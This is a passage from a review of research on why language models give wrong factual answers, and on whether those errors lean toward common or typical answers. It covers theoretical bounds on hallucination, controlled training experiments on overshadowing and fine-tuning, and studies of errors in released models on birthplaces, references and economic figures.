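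The most accurate rule in Feldman's model gives each case it has seen the observed label and every other case the most likely label. It therefore shrinks fully toward the prior on unseen cases and not at all on seen ones. The ledger, by contrast, left a fact unstored after five mentions. The results differ because Feldman's model puts no penalty on storage. He notes that limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model, can disproportionately reduce accuracy on rare groups.

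Memorising a single report also makes sense only if the report is probably true. Feldman's result extends to noisy data when the observed label is still the most likely one, but a surprising fact may not meet that condition. Suppose 5% of published birthplaces for people like Karin Lindqvist are wrong and, in the worst case, every error about a Swedish-born person names Norway. One report of "Norway" then favours Norway by 19 to 1, but the prior favoured Sweden by 45 to 1, so Sweden is still more likely. If only 1% of reports were wrong, Norway would be more likely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) likewise warns that memorisation can reduce accuracy when the data contain many errors.

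### Errors from lossy compression

When a model lacks room for every fact it has seen, it has to store some of them imperfectly. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculated the smallest possible error in an idealised case. There are N questions, each with K equally likely answers, and a learner sees the answers to M of them and has B bits to store what it saw. Then

error ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K).

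The first term is the error on questions the learner saw, where δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate with r bits per fact. The second is the error from guessing on questions it never saw. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact. A memory of 160 bits can hold 50 facts with an error rate of about 1%, but with 500 facts the rate is at least 65%. Storing 48 facts perfectly and guessing the other 452 would give an error rate of 81%, so in theory the learner makes fewer errors by storing a little information about every fact than by storing a few facts perfectly.

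Wang and colleagues do not suggest that language models use such an efficient code, but they saw the same broad pattern when they added small sets of weights to existing models and trained those weights on random facts. Errors on the training facts rose with the number of facts, and with larger sets of added weights, the rise began at a higher number of facts.

Guo and Li studied a different task, in which a model gives a probability that a claim is true. They assume that the true claims are a very small random subset of all plausible claims, and that every claim outside the training set counts as false. They prove that, under log loss, a model with limited memory does best by giving every fact the same high confidence, giving most false claims a probability of zero, and giving the remaining false claims the same confidence as the facts.

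If q is the share of false claims that look just like facts to the model, the memory needed is log₂(1/q) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, that share is about one in 1,000, and each extra bit halves it. No confidence threshold can remove these false claims without also rejecting the facts. When Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B to recognise 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers, its scores for true and false entries came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum memory.

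Capacity limits can thus cause confident errors as well as forgetting. But neither theorem predicts that these errors will tend toward a typical answer, because all answers are equally likely in Wang and colleagues' setting, and the false claims mistaken for facts in Guo and Li's are a random selection.

### Facts that appear once, or never

Unlimited capacity would not remove every error, because some facts never appear in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate for this case:

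rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms.

Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of items seen only once to estimate how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the factual statements in a large sample of text give a fact that appears nowhere else in the sample, about 20% of the factual statements in new text will give facts absent from the sample. A calibrated model should therefore put about 20% of its probability on statements it has not seen. If it cannot tell which of those statements are true, and far more of them are false, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

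The bound uses the number of facts that appear once in the training text to estimate how many facts the text left out. It does not imply that a model will get the facts it saw once wrong. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times, such as references to published articles, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The ledger and the thresholds found by Gu and colleagues describe errors of that kind.

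Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They consider a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can be used as a classifier for this test by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely generated errors would make a good classifier. They prove that the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus a correction for miscalibration and another that is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. If no classifier can recognise the correct birthday of an obscure person, a calibrated model will therefore generate wrong birthdays.

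For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the minimum error rate is again close to the share of questions whose answer appears exactly once in training. One correction subtracts 12 percentage points from this share with a million training examples, but only half a point with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to this minimum, so the bound cannot be much higher in general.

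### Where the assumptions fail

| Result | Main assumptions | How deployed models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman: accuracy requires memorising rare cases | Unlimited storage; the frequency of a case gives no clue to its label | Capacity is limited; writers may mention unusual people more or less often |
| Gu and colleagues: frequency threshold | The learner makes ideal use of its capacity; facts and web text share no information | Gradient training is not ideal; web text repeats facts and contains patterns that help a model guess them |
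| Wang and colleagues: minimum error with limited memory | Answers are independent and equally likely; the model cannot look anything up | Answers follow patterns; many systems can search |
| Guo and Li: some false claims look like facts | Facts are random and very rare among plausible claims; unseen claims count as false | True claims resemble one another; many unseen claims are true |
| Kalai and Vempala: minimum rate of false statements | Documents are independent, free of errors and contain at most one fact each; unseen claims are equally likely to be true; the model is calibrated and receives no prompt | Text contains errors and copies; some claims are more plausible than others; tuning can disturb calibration; users ask questions |
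| Kalai and colleagues: minimum error rate for answers | Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from equally likely options, with one wording; training questions resemble those of users; the model is calibrated | Answers follow patterns and have many wordings; users ask different questions; tuning can disturb calibration |

Among these differences, false statements in the training text add to the minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derived, and unfamiliar questions can too. Losing calibration, by contrast, can let a model escape the bound. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models, though the way developers score answers can make tuned models less likely to abstain.

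### What an uneven prior adds

The failed assumption that matters most for shrinkage is that all answers are equally likely. Kalai and Vempala's example of arbitrary facts is who ate what for lunch, where and when. They exclude "predictable eaters", who have the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit and make fewer errors. The remaining errors would fall on days when such a person ate something else.

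Novelists who write in Swedish show the same effect. Of these, 95% were born in Sweden and 5% in Finland, so a model with no information about a particular novelist will guess Sweden, and its errors will fall only on the Finnish-born. If 20 countries of birth were equally likely, the model would be wrong 95% of the time, and its errors would be spread over many countries.

When the prior is uneven, a model that always chooses the most probable answer makes all its errors in one direction. If the model instead samples answers according to its probabilities, it would call as many Swedish-born novelists Finnish as Finnish-born novelists Swedish. The minimum error rates of Kalai and his co-authors apply to answers sampled in this way.

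Limited memory has a similar effect on the model's answers about novelists whose birthplaces it saw in training. The compression theory that Wang and colleagues used also covers cases where some answers are more common than others. If the model can identify each novelist without using any of this memory, storing every birthplace correctly takes about 286 bits per 1,000 novelists. With only 118 bits, the best possible code makes 25 errors per 1,000. About 24 of them are Finnish-born novelists labelled Swedish, and on average fewer than one is a Swedish-born novelist labelled Finnish. If the two countries were equally common, the best code would divide its errors evenly between them.

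## Training experiments with controlled facts

Researchers can rarely count how often a model's training text mentions a particular person's birthplace. In training experiments, they use invented facts so that they can control how often each one appears.

### Learning the prior before the facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. The researchers drew the attributes at random, so a name did not help predict them. They also varied the order and wording of the sentences, and tested the model on each person with wordings it had never seen for that person. A full training run included about 32 biographies of each person.

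The researchers measured the log loss on the attributes alone, which would be 0 for a model with perfect knowledge of everyone. A model that knows the possible values of an attribute but nothing about individuals does best by spreading its probability evenly over those values. For a birthplace chosen from 800 cities, this gives a loss of 6.7, the natural logarithm of 800. The average over all six attributes is about 6.8, the same loss as guessing among roughly 880 equally likely values.

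The loss first fell quickly to about 6.8 as the model learned which values can follow which kinds of sentence. It then plateaued for a long time, with accuracy near zero. Finally, it fell further as the model learned which attributes belonged to which person. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people.

On the plateau, the model's predictions shrink all the way to the prior. In the statistical formula, B is 1 for every person and drops only in the third phase. This is the clearest example of shrinkage during training because the researchers could calculate the loss of an ideal model that knew only the prior, and the real model's loss settled at that value. Nobody knows the prior exactly for released models. But the experiment could not show errors leaning toward a typical answer, since all values were equally likely. If 90% of the people had been born in Sweden,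 a model on the plateau would presumably have given Sweden as everyone's birthplace.

The plateau seems to arise from how the model uses attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier words. Early in training, when the model predicted an attribute, its attention to the person's name fell below the starting level, and it relied on the words that indicated the type of attribute. Those words are enough to learn the prior. Attention to the name recovered during the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a fully trained model, the plateau disappeared. They also suggest that a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the attributes are specific to that person, which would explain why larger populations took longer.

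### Uneven exposure and confident errors

Real text mentions some people far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the frequency of the i-th most common person proportional to 1/i^α, where a higher α means a more uneven distribution. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, probably because a few frequent people are enough for the model to learn to use names. But the model also learned about rare people more slowly when the data was uneven. In a run with 128,000 people, 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model answered confidently and correctly about these "celebrities" but reached only about 50% accuracy on the others, each of whom had appeared in about 11 biographies.

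*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) used invented biographies, each shown a known number of times, and found that pretraining with four-bit numbers, which saves computing power, slows the learning of rare facts.

As the model in Zucchet and colleagues' main experiment acquired knowledge, it began to give confident wrong answers about people it had not been trained on. The researchers tested it on 16,000 invented people who were absent from the training text, for whom the best possible loss is 6.8. These errors pushed the loss above that level shortly after the plateau ended. The model was still less confident in these answers than in its answers about people in the training text.

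These errors come from too little shrinkage. An ideal model would have kept its answers about people it had never seen at the prior, but this one seems to have treated an unfamiliar name as evidence, and Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training text influenced those answers. A model can therefore shrink too much for people it has seen a few times and too little for people it has never seen, and a confident error alone is not enough to tell which happened.

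### When the name gives a hint

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, ran an experiment much closer to the Lindqvist case. They invented 20,000 people and tied surnames to attributes such as birthplace. They gave each person the attribute assigned to the surname with probability ρ, which they could adjust, and otherwise drew one at random. The pretraining text described 10,000 of these people, each in 50 different wordings. It contained no errors, so in principle a model could learn every exception.

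A stronger link between surname and attribute made models much less accurate about people in the training text. It also made them less likely to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in it, although they had been trained to do so. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not solve either problem. Methods for detecting errors from a model's confidence or internal activity worked much less well at a ρ of 0.9 than at zero, as expected if a surname can make the model confident in a wrong answer.

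The loss of accuracy on known people is harder to interpret. If ρ is 0.9, a model that always guesses from the surname is correct for at least 90% of people on any attribute tied to surnames, so such guesses alone should not lower accuracy much. The models had also learned to refuse questions about strangers with similar names, and some of the loss may come from refusing questions about people they knew. The accuracy score also averages over people who fit their surname's pattern and people who do not, so it does not show how much less accurate the models were on the exceptions.

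### Overshadowing

Experiments on overshadowing directly measure errors on exceptions. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five existing models, which means they trained them further, on a small, specialised dataset of invented facts. In each set of facts, one answer was much more common than another. In one example from the location task, the answer is "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for one. The Istanbul event is the company Majorette's decision to move its headquarters from Paris to London, so nothing in the description suggests Istanbul.

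Each event appears equally often in this example, so the Dubai and Istanbul events are like the two equally obscure painters named Lindqvist. A model that shrinks toward the common answer will output "Dubai" for the Majorette event too.

The researchers divided the rate at which a model wrongly gave the common answer to the rare question by the rate at which it correctly gave that answer to the common questions. This relative error rate excludes other wrong answers, so it measures only mistakes in the direction that shrinkage predicts. The table shows the rate for the location task, in percent, as the common answer became more dominant.

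| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.8 | 40.2 | 52.4 | 76.0 |
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) | 32.6 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

Overshadowing also occurred in questions about dates, gender and negation, though for the last two, the smallest model's rate did not rise steadily with the imbalance. Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to overgeneralisation, in which the model extends the common pattern to cases that do not fit it. In support, they found that the error rate rose when they increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and usually helps models generalise.

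### A law for overshadowing

A follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), tried to predict the error rate from three quantities. In its example, "Happy New" continues with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" continues with "Day". Both contain "Happy", so only "New" or "Groundhog" determines which continuation is right. For the experiment, the researchers built such statements from random tokens and trained models on them from scratch, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand.

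Relative popularity, P, is the number of statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one, and it ranged from 2 to 100. Relative length, L, is the length of the shared and distinctive words together, divided by the length of the distinctive words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", for example, the researchers count seven tokens, of which only "singer" is distinctive, so L is 7. A model that overlooks this word may name Kim Jong Un. The third quantity is model size, S. Varying one quantity at a time, the researchers fitted the relative error rate R with equations of the same form:

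R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀), R = γ log(S/S₀),

where α, β, γ, P₀, L₀ and S₀ are constants estimated from the data. According to the first equation, every doubling of relative popularity adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate. Llama-2-7B's results in the table roughly fit this, with a rise of about 7 points per doubling.

The researchers then used the equations fitted on random tokens to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on natural-language questions. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, or about 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%. This is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to random tokens. The paper also proposes a decoding method that gives more weight to the overlooked words.

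A logarithmic law can hold only over a limited range, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had already reached that limit at a ratio of 100:1. GPT-J-6B also departs from the law in the table, as its error rate rose by about 12 points when the ratio doubled from 25:1 to 50:1 and by about 24 points when it doubled again to 100:1.

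The claim that larger models overshadow more is the least secure part of the law. In the 2024 study, much of the apparent size effect came from comparing different model families, which also differ in design and earlier training. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random tokens was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, between 78% and 79% at the three intermediate sizes, and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. At 100:1, the smallest Pythia model had a higher rate than the largest, 95.8% against 92.7%.

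### Room for rare patterns

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted new tasks at controlled frequencies into the ordinary training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

A simplified model of learning explains why. As in the knapsack comparison, a network with limited capacity does best to keep the patterns that lower the total loss most, so a small network fills up with patterns from common tasks. In experiments with this model, small networks briefly learned a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it when training on common tasks resumed. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on those tasks changed the weights less, and they retained the rare task until it next appeared.

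The two sets of results are compatible. Huang and colleagues measured whether a model could learn a rare task at all, while the overshadowing experiments used rare facts that shared most of their wording with common ones. A larger model may both have more room for rare facts and generalise more strongly from shared wording. Studies of observed errors could show which effect is stronger in released models.

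### Does training favour the truth?

In the overshadowing experiments, the wrong answer was also the more common one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed this difference in frequency by training models on 5,000 mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, they were coherent, meaning that one false rule produced all the wrong answers to problems of the same type.

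The usual test for a preference is whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This test favors the correct solution. Suppose an error can take 12 forms, the average for the random errors here, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is more probable in every comparison, even though the model has only reproduced the training frequencies.

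Krestnikov therefore used a different measure:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(every possible wrong solution)].

A model that only reproduces the training frequencies has a share of 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters had a share of 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. Models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters had shares of 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%. Small models also give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so these lower shares do not show a preference for errors. On a second set of problems, built differently, the preference for the truth appeared at 12 million parameters.

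When the errors were coherent, the models showed no preference at any size. The shares ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and were closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The exception was a different kind of false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem. Models of every size preferred the truth to this rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why.

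Krestnikov designed two experiments to test the idea that training favours the truth because true answers are easier to compress. A model can derive correct answers from one compact rule but has to memorise random errors individually. Krestnikov concluded that both experiments had measured something else. In one, the wrong answers came from several false rules instead of one. Going from one false rule to two raised the model's success in pairwise comparisons from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the correct answer's share of the probability stayed at about 48%. The rise came entirely from splitting the probability of error between two wrong answers.

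The other experiment used a single false rule that required the model to store between 1 and 64 constants. If models disfavour falsehoods that are harder to compress, the share should rise with the number of constants, but in the 86-million-parameter model it fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. A version of the measure that counted only the wrong solution in the training text rose to 71.8%, because models that had not learned the constants spread their probability over other wrong solutions. These results do not contradict the general view of training as compression, but they leave no direct evidence that compression explains the preference for truth.

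A further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, suggested that the predictability of the wrong solution matters. When the wrong solution was chosen at random, the correct share was 54.5% to 56.8%. When a digit in the problem determined the choice, so that the model could learn to predict it, the share fell to 43.1% to 44.7%. Krestnikov notes that the lower figures could reflect less confidence in the correct answer rather than a move toward the false one. When the correct solution was compared only with the wrong one in the training text, the 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct one 65.1% of the probability.

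Frequency had a much stronger effect. When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they did so in 90%. If biographers routinely call people named Lindqvist Swedish, their shared assumption is a coherent error. In these experiments, training gave models little protection against coherent errors that were as common as correct solutions, and none when the errors were more common.

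### Learning to guess during fine-tuning

A model can also learn to give typical answers during fine-tuning, after it has stored the facts. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, first showed this in a simulation where every fact had appeared in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about either the most frequent or the least frequent facts. Fine-tuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy, even when the model could recall all the facts in their original format.

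They explain this using a simple model with one attention layer, which can draw on either the subject of a question or the relation, such as "occupation". If the stored fact about the subject is weak, the relation predicts the answer better, so a training step moves attention from the subject to the relation. Because many questions share a relation, this also affects questions about other subjects. The model may then answer "actor" when asked about someone's occupation, although its weights still contain the right answer.

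To test the explanation, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B separately on two sets of real questions with the same relations and the same three answers, "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One set asked about well-known subjects, such as the country of Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones, such as the sport that Patrick Edema plays. The test questions all had other answers, so guessing one of the three was always wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after fine-tuning on well-known subjects and 37.4% after fine-tuning on obscure ones. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the difference appeared on less popular ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject of the question, as the explanation predicts.

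This is strong evidence that the choice of fine-tuning facts affects recall, since the answers and relations were the same in both sets. The evidence that the model was guessing from the relation is less direct. It comes from accuracy and attention patterns, not from a count of how often the wrong answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor".

A later result suggests that fine-tuning on little-known facts is not always harmful. Zucchet and colleagues trained their model further on the 120,000 less frequent people from the celebrity experiment, and its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. However, they tested the same people they had trained on and kept the same format, whereas Ghosal and colleagues changed the format and tested different facts.

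### From controlled facts to real ones

Together, these experiments show that frequency can cause errors toward the common answer. Zhang and colleagues held wording and model size fixed and changed only the balance of answers, and the error rate rose even though every training statement counted as true. Ghosal and colleagues changed recall by changing only how well known the subjects were. Studies of released models cannot establish cause as directly, because well-known people also appear in more languages, sources and contexts than obscure ones.

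How well a model learns a fact depends on the variety of its presentation as well as its frequency. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model needed biographies that varied the order of the facts and, to some extent, the wording. *Stats or Facts*, which used artificial data to separate facts from the surrounding text patterns, found that too little variety in context could be catastrophic for recall. A model may therefore learn one fact much better than another that is mentioned equally often.

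Artificial text also leaves out most of the evidence a real model could use. A biography of Lindqvist of Duluth might mention an American school, a local newspaper and relatives in Minnesota, all of which make his birthplace easier to learn. The invented biographies contained no such connections, and in the overshadowing experiments a few tokens were often the only evidence against the common answer. The error rates from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often released models make such errors.

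Krestnikov's experiment with real text shows that the same degree of control is hard to keep. Krestnikov replaced one name at random in Wikipedia paragraphs, which allowed about 2,800 wrong versions. Even a model trained only on the true paragraphs gave the correct version just 5.6% of the total probability, so the measure could not detect a preference for truth.

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and most were far smaller. None of the experiments included preference tuning, which can change how a model chooses among the answers it has learned.

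## Observed errors: are wrong answers more typical than the right ones?

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2023 that linked models' accuracy to how often a subject appears in text. Kandpal and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and the number of training documents containing the relevant entity. Mallen and colleagues found that models' memory was reliable only for popular entities.

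These results fit shrinkage and random guessing equally well. Suppose two models each give the wrong birthplace for 60 out of 100 obscure painters. One names Stockholm all 60 times, and the other names 60 different towns. A graph of accuracy against frequency would look the same for both, so only the wrong answers can show whether a model errs toward typical answers.

### Famous cities and obscure directors

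*Popular but Wrong* (Ni et al., first posted in May 2025 and later revised) examines the wrong answers language models gave when asked for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. Ni and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model chose the most probable token at every step. They measured the popularity of a person or place by counting the Wikipedia pages about it in different languages.

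In the five models other than ChatGPT, 44% to 79% of wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, depending on the model and subject. Ni and colleagues did not compare these figures with random guessing, but the median popularities they report for ChatGPT allow a rough comparison.

| Question | Correct answer, when ChatGPT was right | Correct answer, when ChatGPT was wrong | ChatGPT's wrong answer |
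|---|---|---|---|
| Film director | 28 | 21 | 5 |
| Song performer | 64 | 31.5 | 39 |
| Player's birthplace | 132 | 75 | 186 |

If guesses were picked at random from all the correct answers to the same kind of question, their median popularity would lie between the first two figures in each row. The median for ChatGPT's wrong answers was well above that range for birthplaces, inside it for performers, and far below it for directors. The two smaller models with comparable birthplace figures also had medians above the range for birthplaces, at 149 and 191. Their wrong directors were closer in popularity to a random pick than ChatGPT's were.

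The birthplace results are good evidence of a pull toward typical answers. If a model has no information about a person except that they play basketball, its best guess is a big city, and the wrong answers did concentrate on a few big cities. Errors were also more common for players from less well-known places, as shrinkage predicts. Ni and colleagues correlated accuracy with the popularity of the true birthplace, holding constant the popularity of the player and the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.32 for the three models they analysed. For film directors, the correlations were close to zero in all six models.

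Films have no obvious typical director. The title of a little-known Hungarian comedy might suggest a Hungarian director of comedies, who would probably be little known too. Such a wrong answer would be typical of similar films but less popular than many correct answers. The low figure may also include names that do not exist, since Ni and colleagues assigned zero popularity to names they could not find.

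The film results therefore rule out a general tendency to replace the truth with something more famous, but models may still be pulled toward the typical answer on questions that have one. To test this narrower claim, researchers need to decide what is typical before they look at the errors, because otherwise almost any wrong answer could count as typical of something. They could, for example, count the birthplaces of players with the same nationality.

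Some errors may instead arise because the wrong answer often appears with the subject, as when a model names a film's producer rather than its director. In 20% to 40% of ChatGPT's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more Wikipedia articles than the correct one did. For birthplaces, the figure was 33% to 47% in the other five models. Models may be naming the city where a player's team is based, though Ni and colleagues did not test this. Of the wrong cities that were more popular than the true birthplace, about half also appeared with the player in more articles, so popularity may not explain those errors. A typical player and birthplace appear together in only one to three articles, so a single article can change how an error is classified.

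Shrinkage alone does not explain how confident the models were. Qwen2-7B got 9.8% of the birthplaces right, with an average confidence of 75%. No city is the birthplace of three-quarters of basketball players, so a model that fell back on a calibrated prior would have been much less confident. Part of the gap arises because Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. Once a model has produced "Los", the token "Angeles" is nearly certain and raises the average. They also found that popularity can help correct a model's confidence.

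### Predictable errors in references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. They checked the 8,913 references with SourceVerify, a service that compares titles, authors and other details with online databases. Smith co-founded the service, so the other authors tested it against human ratings. Its results matched the ratings 94.4% of the time, and every mismatch was a real paper that SourceVerify had failed to confirm.

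Each reference received a quality score from 0 to 1, based on how well its details matched a real work and how relevant it was to the topic. For 16 models whose sizes are public, the scores approximately followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19.

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for the amount of training text about it. On a topic with 1.2 million works, the formula gives a score of 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. On a topic with 32 works, the scores are 0.04 and 0.35. Making a model ten times larger raises the score as much as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600.

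The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. Models of the same size differed by up to 0.23, so training matters as well. Newer and larger models also had trouble with rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest overall score at 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81 overall.

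These scores measure how good the references were, not whether the wrong ones were typical. But the weakest models' errors suggest a pull toward common answers. Qwen3-8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. A common surname is a reasonable guess when a model has to name an author without a particular paper to draw on. Eight of Llama 3.2-1B's nine political science references were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years.

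Correct references also tended to be to well-known works. The real papers that Llama 3.1-8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This is weaker evidence of shrinkage than naming a famous city as the birthplace of someone born elsewhere, because the models could choose which papers to list, and a famous paper is a good answer to a request for relevant references.

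### Do larger models make more typical errors?

Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall references better. Under the overshadowing law, however, errors toward the common answer increase with model size, and Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors did not become rarer. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result in larger models |
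|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Quality of all references produced | Higher |
| Tan and colleagues | Number of questions with the same wrong answer in every sample | Stable or slightly higher |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rate of giving the common answer to the rare question, relative to correct use of that answer | Higher, but with weak evidence for an effect of size |

Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions wrongly, 300 of them with the same error each time. A larger model makes only 500 errors, but 300 are still repeated ones, so the repeated share rises from 30% to 60%. The same model could therefore show both Smith and colleagues' improvement and Tan and colleagues' persistent errors.

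Repeated errors are also not necessarily typical. Tan and colleagues drew their 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely answers by squaring token probabilities and rescaling them. Even so, a model that gives Lindqvist of Duluth a 73% probability of being Swedish would say "Sweden" in all 15 samples only about one time in five. Most repeated errors must therefore come from more sharply peaked probabilities than that. If larger models have more sharply peaked probabilities in general, they will repeat some errors that used to vary, even if the pull toward the prior does not increase. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from supervised training.

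Repeated errors are hard to detect from a model's own behaviour. One common method takes several samples and treats variation in their meaning as a sign of error. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1-8B, it scored 0.88 at separating varying errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.46 for repeated errors. A detector trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.79 on repeated errors, and adding the internal activity of a second model as it read the same answer raised this to 0.87. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, even a smaller model from another family helped slightly. The second model would have been less useful if the same prior had drawn both models to the same wrong answers.

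Two other studies from 2026 show that larger models can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on questions for which documents give more than one account. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the accounts 5% of the time on average, and the best model with over a trillion did so 52% of the time. Larger models also gave only some of the accounts more often.

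The questions in *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) were about made-up concepts, such as a "Polish Amarante municipal election", so any substantive answer was an error. When asked where made-up events and other entities were located, Qwen 3 models answered 33% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 16% at 14 billion and 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3's rate rose from 4% at 8 billion to 36% at 70 billion. A larger model may thus guess more often about unfamiliar subjects while knowing more about familiar ones. Jung and Gonen did not measure whether the guesses were typical.

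Differences in measurement do not fully resolve the conflict. The overshadowing law concerns errors on rare facts, and better recall of rare facts should reduce those errors. Ni and colleagues' results for the three Qwen2.5 models are a more direct check, because they show how the direction of errors changed with model size. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that were more popular than the correct one.

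| Question | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film director | 56 | 48 | 55 |
| Song performer | 60 | 44 | 52 |
| Player's birthplace | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Only the birthplace errors were more skewed toward popular answers in larger models, and the increase was small. These results provide little support for a general rule that larger models make more typical errors. They can't rule it out, however, because they cover only three models from one family, and the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than the 14-billion-parameter one on films and songs.

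### Estimates of real quantities

Numerical answers allow a clearer test, because shrinkage should make high values come out too low and low values too high.

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found this pattern when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US economic growth. For quarters between 1980 and 2019, its estimates were about 0.75 percentage points higher for each additional point of actual growth, measured at an annual rate. On average, it would estimate growth of about −2% for a quarter when actual growth was −4%, and about 7% for one when it was 8%. Its estimates of unemployment were much more accurate, with a typical error of about 0.1 points. But unemployment changes slowly, so even an average of neighbouring quarters would be fairly accurate.

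The model may not have been pulling its growth estimates toward a long-run average. Crane and colleagues found that it mixed the figures first published for a quarter with later revisions, even when they asked for only one. It may also have blended neighbouring quarters, because its errors were related to unexpected growth in the following quarter, but only after the researchers controlled for other growth figures. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

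In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested more recent models for something closer to shrinkage between groups. They started with survey ratings of how appropriate people in 90 societies find 150 scenarios, such as a particular behaviour at a party or a funeral. They then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating. The estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did.

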